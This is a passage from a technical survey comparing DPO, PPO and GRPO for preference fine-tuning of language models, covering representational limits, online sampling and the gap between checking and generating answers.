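The term added 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. The log-probability of the preferred GSM8K solutions rose during training with the term but fell with standard DPO, especially when the model had first gone through SFT on them. In both cases the gap between preferred and rejected solutions kept growing, so a developer who watched only that gap would have missed the fall.

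DPO after SFT lowered the model's scores by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH but raised its ARC-Challenge score by 3.7 (second and fourth rows). The math tasks require an exact answer at the end of a long calculation, while ARC-Challenge only requires choosing a letter. The results fit the idea that displacement does the most harm where few answers are correct, though three benchmarks can't establish it.

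The extra term is a form of SFT, so part of the gain might come from imitating correct solutions. Imitation can't explain all of it, because SFT alone reached only 65.2% on GSM8K. Pang and colleagues found that SFT on the correct solutions also made the incorrect ones more likely, and the DPO part of the loss counteracts this. Their pairs came almost entirely from the model being trained, and they say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the answers come from other sources.

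Falling likelihood does not fully explain PPO's lead either. In *VinePPO*, PPO beat DPO-Positive, which has a similar safeguard against this, in three of the four math comparisons.

### Limits on what the model can represent

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can freely set the probability of every answer to every prompt. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan and colleagues show that, under this constraint, DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited, perfectly labelled pairs and exact optimisation.

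With unlimited data, DPO chooses the policy whose implied preferences are closest to the true ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{*}_{ij}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $p^{*}_{ij}$ is the true probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$, $p^{\theta}_{ij}$ is the probability that the policy implies, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two. The counts matter only if no policy matches all the true preferences, in which case DPO fits the most frequent comparisons best.

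Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make B more likely only by making A less likely. The table shows the calculation with β = 1.

| Training | θ | A | B (best) | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
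| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A and C | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A and B | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| Exact optimum of the shared objective | about −1 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

A beats C 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting θ to 1, which lowers the probability of the best answer to 9%. Every label is consistent with the true rewards, and only the mix of pairs differs between the second and third rows. Given enough data, a reward model that could express all three rewards would learn them from either mix, and PPO could then find the policy in the last row.

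Xu and colleagues' argument concerns answers missing from the data, whereas in this example every answer has a substantial reference probability and appears in some pairs. The example's weakness is its one-parameter policy. A language model has billions of parameters, so the example doesn't show how severe such compromises are in practice. The general results of Gopalan and colleagues also rely on an approximation that holds when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference.

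To remedy this, AuxDPO gives each training answer an adjustable correction to its implied reward. A penalty restricts these corrections to ones that would not change the best achievable policy. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after standard DPO and 25.4% before training. On the math questions, AuxDPO scored 22.3% and DPO 16.5%. These results suggest that a model can learn more from the same pairs than DPO's loss allows, but the comparison did not include PPO.

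### When PPO should win and when DPO should

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about the reward model. They again assume unlimited data. In the table, "PPO" means any method that first fits a reward model and then optimises it exactly.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
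| Policy can express the ideal policy | Both reach the ideal policy | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | PPO does at least as well | Either can win |

When the policy is too limited but the reward model is not, PPO still finds the best policy available, whereas DPO may settle on a worse one. When the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, PPO optimises the wrong target, a problem DPO avoids. When both are too limited, the result depends on whether the reward model or DPO's implied reward is closer to the true reward.

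Test-based rewards belong in the left column because running the tests gives the reward directly, apart from errors in the tests. PPO should then do at least as well as DPO, as it did on APPS. Shi and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF results as a case of perfect rewards, but PPO used a learned reward model in those experiments. The Tülu 2.5 experiments fit the theory loosely, since PPO's math scores rose with a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback and fell with the two reward models trained on a data mixture.

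For learned rewards, the theory needs a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker of the two models. Shi and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to score complete answers, while a policy has to choose each token according to what is likely to follow it. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. If the reference model would finish correctly 10% of the time after a certain token, the ideal policy has to treat that token as worth

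$$0.1\,\log\!\big(0.9+0.1\,e^{10}\big)\approx 0.77.$$

If the reference model would finish a partial answer correctly only 1% of the time, the value of that partial answer is 0.54. The policy has to encode such a value for every partial answer, and these values depend on the reference model as well as the reward.

The more complicated target can also require more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least proportional to $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 345, compared with 1,000 for $d$. But the faster rate requires an estimator that is given the number of relevant features and searches for them, which is impractical at scale and is not how developers train reward models. For a more practical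 estimator, the paper's guarantee is no better than DPO's at the sample sizes where DPO's lower bound applies.

Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on safety preferences with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. The reinforcement-learning method did better when only the policy was weak. A version of DPO that used fresh samples did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was weak too. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implied reward did as the data became scarcer.

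## Does DPO catch up when it learns from fresh samples?

On math, DPO catches up with GRPO when it trains on answers from recent versions of the model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. DPO reached 53.7% when trained on answers from the starting model and 58.7% when trained on answers from the latest version, while GRPO reached 58.1%. The study did not include PPO or code. On competitive programming, Xu and colleagues found that DPO-Iter scored below the SFT model even when trained on the model's own programs, though their setup leaves several possible explanations for the low score.

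### Loss, scorer and samples

PPO uses a different loss from standard DPO, gets its feedback from a separate scorer (a reward model or a set of tests), and trains on answers that the current model has just written. The value model counts as part of the loss here, because it determines how a single score becomes an update for every token. When PPO beats standard DPO, any of these three differences could be responsible.

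To separate the effects of fresh samples, the loss, the reward model and the value model, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues kept DPO's loss and the scorer fixed and varied how recent a copy of the model wrote the answers. They also compared DPO with GRPO, using answers from the current model and the same scorer for both. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues kept DPO's loss and the preference labels fixed and added a reward model to score new answers. The *VinePPO* experiments bear on the value model, which PPO has and GRPO doesn't.

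| What changes | What stays the same | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the answers | DPO loss, scorer | Lanchantin and colleagues: offline and online DPO |
| Loss | Scorer, current answers | Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO and GRPO |
| Value model | Scorer, number of samples | *VinePPO*: PPO and GRPO |
| Scorer and answers together | DPO loss, preference labels | Swamy and colleagues: offline and online DPO |

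### Four rounds that worked for safety

Xu and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO-Iter on SafeRLHF. They started from SFT (Safe), the model fine-tuned on safe answers, and used a learned reward model to label the new responses.

| DPO-Iter round | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
| 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

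Standard DPO, trained on the dataset's own pairs from the same starting model, gave 71.8% safe answers. The first round changed both the answers and the source of the labels, so its 15-point gain could come from either. The second round's 13-point gain is better evidence for fresh samples because, if the reward model stayed the same, only the answers and the reference model changed.

With fresh samples, DPO caught up with PPO in safety but not in helpfulness. Its helpfulness score hardly changed over the four rounds and stayed far below the +4.47 that PPO reached from the same starting model.

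### Why the same method may have failed on code

Xu and colleagues take the code results as a sign that DPO is still unsatisfactory on hard tasks even when the preference labels are nearly perfect, since labels based on test cases are rarely wrong. But they ran DPO-Iter differently on code than on safety, in ways that probably hurt its code results.

The model wrote only five programs per problem. If 2% of its programs for a problem pass, a set of five includes a passing program about 10% of the time, and a set of 64 about 73% of the time. Five samples were therefore too few to include a passing program for most hard problems.

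The human solutions that replaced missing passing programs may also have hurt DPO. They differ from the model's programs in style as well as correctness, and DPO can lower its loss by learning the difference in style. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems for which the model found no correct answer in their math experiments. DPO did improve code models when Miao and colleagues trained them only on the models' own programs. The problems in that study were much easier, but the contrast makes the human solutions a plausible reason that DPO did worse here.

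The number of sampling rounds may also matter. For code, Xu and colleagues describe sampling from the starting model and mention no later rounds, whereas PPO wrote new programs throughout its training. On SafeRLHF, DPO-Iter scored about 13 points worse after one round than it eventually did.

No experiment separates these explanations. A useful one would train DPO on APPS with more programs per problem, exclude problems without a passing program, and sample new programs about every hundred updates. If DPO still scored below the SFT model, its loss would be the more likely cause.

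### How often the answers need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues ran almost this experiment on math. A copy of the model, the generator, wrote the answers, and they updated it to the trained model's weights after every $s$ training steps. Training was fully online at $s=1$ and offline when the generator never changed. They call the settings in between semi-online. Each batch held 64 problems, so at $s=100$ the model trained on about 6,400 problems before the generator was updated.

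The problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems with known answers. A program checked each final answer, and for each problem DPO learned from one correct solution and one wrong one, both chosen at random. Neither DPO nor GRPO learned anything from a problem if its solutions were all correct or all wrong. Even the offline run used the model's own initial answers and the same checker, so it had better data than DPO usually gets from a public dataset.

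| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO scored 2.4 points below GRPO on the NuminaMath test set of 1,980 problems. Sampling new answers every 100 updates raised DPO's score by 2.9 points, which more than closed the gap. Sampling every 10 updates added another 0.1 points, and sampling after every update added 0.2 more. On MATH500, offline DPO trailed by 4.4 points. Sampling every 100, 10 and 1 updates raised its score by 5.2, 3.5 and 5.0 points respectively, so more frequent sampling did not consistently raise the score further.

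Refreshing the samples every 100 updates, the slowest rate in the experiment, gave nearly all the benefit. The experiment included nothing between that rate and never refreshing, so it is unclear how much less often the samples could be refreshed without losing the benefit. A handful of DPO-Iter rounds might fall in that untested range.

The scores of the online and semi-online runs are too close to rank. On NuminaMath they are within 0.8 points of GRPO's, with reported standard errors of about 0.5. Those errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem, not from repeating the training, so retraining each method could change the order. On AMC23, a small set of contest problems, the standard errors are around 5 points.

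### The reference model moved too

In the math experiments, the offline DPO run kept its reference model fixed, while the semi-online and online runs updated the reference along with the generator. Part of the five-point gain on MATH500 could therefore come from updating the reference rather than from fresh samples. Updating the reference also helped PPO on APPS.

When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on math with a fixed reference, the answers became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Early in that run, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones. Online training can amplify this pattern because each new batch comes from a model that already writes shorter answers. Fresh samples evidently created this risk for DPO on math, and the moving reference reduced it.

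The chat experiments are a cleaner test because every DPO run kept the reference model fixed and used the same settings. The model trained for up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | Arena Hard, GPT-4o | Arena Hard, GPT-4 |
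|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 61.1 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 59.4 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | 58.5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 | 55.0 |

The column headings name the judge. (Two headings in the paper's main chat table appear to be swapped, because a later table attaches the same scores to the other benchmark. The arrangement here follows the later table.)

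Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, so fresh samples helped a lot even with a fixed reference model. Online DPO also beat GRPO in three of the four columns. On Arena Hard, GRPO led by 3.9 points when GPT-4o was the judge, but online DPO led by 5.1 points when the older GPT-4 was.

These gains had drawbacks. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the online models learned to write them, even though Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which saved model to keep. After online DPO on chat alone, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, because training on fresh samples improves whatever the scorer measures and the reward model did not measure mathematical accuracy. A model trained on both chat and maths prompts, each with its own scorer, reached 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge.

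Refreshing the samples often may also keep preferred answers from becoming less likely, a problem Pang and colleagues countered with an extra term in the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues added a similar term to their online and semi-online runs on math and saw no benefit. Even without the term, the preferred answers had not become much less likely.

### Why online DPO and GRPO perform alike

The two methods push the model in closely related directions. Suppose the model writes $K$ answers to a problem, and the $m$ correct ones get a reward of 1 while the $n$ wrong ones get 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and, in its usual form, divides by the standard deviation. Each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$, and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{m/n}$. With 2 correct answers out of 8, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58.

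Let $s(y)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $y$, that is, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make $y$ more likely. Write $\bar s^{+}$ for its average over the correct answers and $\bar s^{-}$ for its average over the wrong ones. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the following update directions for GRPO on the whole group and DPO on one pair:

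$$g_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big),\qquad g_{\mathrm{DPO}}=w\,\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$$

GRPO and DPO both make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, but they weight their updates differently. GRPO's weight depends on how many answers are correct and is largest when half are. DPO's weight $w$ shrinks as the model separates a pair more widely than the reference model does, so DPO makes smaller updates on pairs the model already ranks well.

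The derivation assumes binary rewards and leaves out PPO-style clipping. It also treats each answer as a single unit, so it does not cover PPO with a value model, which can reward some tokens in an answer and penalise others.

*It Takes Two*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, examines this similarity. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they found that GRPO with two answers per prompt matched GRPO with sixteen, which would cut the text to generate by a factor of eight. The guide adds that two answers work best when the model solves 30% to 70% of the problems, because on harder ones both answers often fail. At a 50% success rate, a pair contains one correct and one wrong answer half the time. Contest programming is much closer to a 1% success rate, at which a pair contains both kinds only 2% of the time and a group of sixteen does about 15% of the time.

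A GRPO variant led DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, which Li considers a partial contradiction of Wu and colleagues. However, DPO in that comparison trained on pairs collected in advance, while the formulas apply when both methods learn from the same answers. The difference in samples could explain Li's result at least as easily as the difference in loss.

The results of Lanchantin and colleagues fit the claim about two answers less well. DPO did no better when it used every possible pair of correct and wrong answers instead of one random pair, and adding the GRPO loss to DPO's made no substantial difference. A larger group did help GRPO up to a point, as it reached 55.7% on MATH500 with four answers per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

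DPO can match GRPO and still do worse than PPO. In *VinePPO*, GRPO also learned from fresh samples and did no better than DPO-Positive, but PPO beat both in three of the four comparisons. Fresh samples probably let DPO match methods such as GRPO that give every token in an answer the same credit, but PPO's value model can still give PPO an advantage on math.

### What a separate scorer adds

The benefit of fresh samples is puzzling when a reward model labels them, because the reward model learned from the same preference pairs that DPO could have used directly. Its labels contain no new human judgements, and processing a dataset cannot add information to it.

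Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method end at the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They then test this on summaries of Reddit posts, using open Pythia models.

The reward model started from the same SFT model as DPO and trained on the same pairs. In the online runs, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO. The online and offline runs shared all their settings and took the same number of updates from the SFT model. Online DPO still clearly beat offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge. In a test with different amounts of preference data, its win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher at every amount.

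Earlier papers offered several explanations for such gaps. Tang and colleagues (2024) concluded that feedback on the model's current answers is valuable in itself. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) argued that online methods do better when the highest rewards lie outside the answers in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept much of the evidence but object that neither account explains why a reward model and a policy would learn different things from the same data.

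One of their experiments shows that the reward model was useful because it could judge answers from an improved model. They built a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. When the reward model relabelled summaries from the SFT model, DPO did about as well as it had with GPT-4o's labels. But when the DPO-trained model wrote new summaries and the reward model ranked them, another round of DPO improved the model further.

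They also checked whether online DPO simply benefits from more training examples. Having the reward model rank summaries of additional posts nearly tripled the number of examples but hardly raised the win rate.

### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gap between generation and verification. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it avoids the walls and ends at the exit, while finding a route requires choosing the right direction at every junction. A reward model only has to learn to check, which may take fewer examples than a policy needs to learn the route. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that score well on this simple check, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

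DPO still faces the harder task even though it treats the policy as a reward model, because each token's probability has to reflect what might follow it. On held-out preferences, an ordinary reward model was the most accurate, followed by one built from a sum of token log-probabilities, and then by DPO's version, which also includes the reference model. The ordinary reward model was also the best at picking a good summary from many candidates.

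If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model summarised a post in two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A scorer would need to know the human summaries to predict this reward, and a model that knew them could copy them. Online DPO brought no improvement on this task.

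Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and a reward model without access to the human summaries is likely to predict ROUGE-L poorly, which would hurt the results of any method that relied on it. An extra pass of offline DPO did raise the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the model had not reached the maximum.

For code, the argument suggests a large advantage for methods that use a scorer, since running tests is far easier than writing a program that passes them. Each test run also gives a new label that was not in the original data, which resolves the puzzle about information. The same holds for math problems with known answers. Swamy and colleagues tested neither code nor math, but they expect the online advantage to grow on tasks that need longer planning.

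It is less clear whether conversations are easier to judge than to write, but the gap on summaries suggests that they often are. The methods should differ little on very short answers. In the Tülu 2.5 experiments, the reward model scored programs without running them, which makes checking much harder and might be one reason PPO's lead on code was modest.

DPO-Iter's failure on APPS is harder to explain by this argument. Test cases scored its samples, and most of those samples were the model's own programs, so it should have improved on SFT. Either the setup's shortcomings outweighed these advantages, or DPO's loss is poorly suited to hard programming problems.

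### A gap that fresh samples may leave

Shi and colleagues prove that fresh samples cannot always close the gap between DPO and the two-stage method, even with unlimited data. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy cannot express the ideal policy, online DPO may produce a worse policy than that method. This holds even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed for online DPO that draws some answers from two versions of the policy, one slightly closer to the reference model and one slightly further from it.

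The three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues shows roughly how large such a gap can be. In that example, offline DPO reached an average reward of 0.85 or 1.20, depending on the mix of pairs, and the optimum was 1.42. If DPO instead draws every pair from its current policy and the labels follow the true preferences, the policy's single parameter settles at about −0.87. The policy then chooses the best answer 63% of the time and has an average reward of 1.36, so fresh samples remove most of the loss here but not all of it.

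However, Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can outperform both the two-stage method and offline DPO when the reward model and the policy are both too limited and can express the same rewards. Online DPO trains on fresh pairs, so it fits the preferences most closely on the answers the current policy writes, while a reward model fitted once to older answers keeps its errors.
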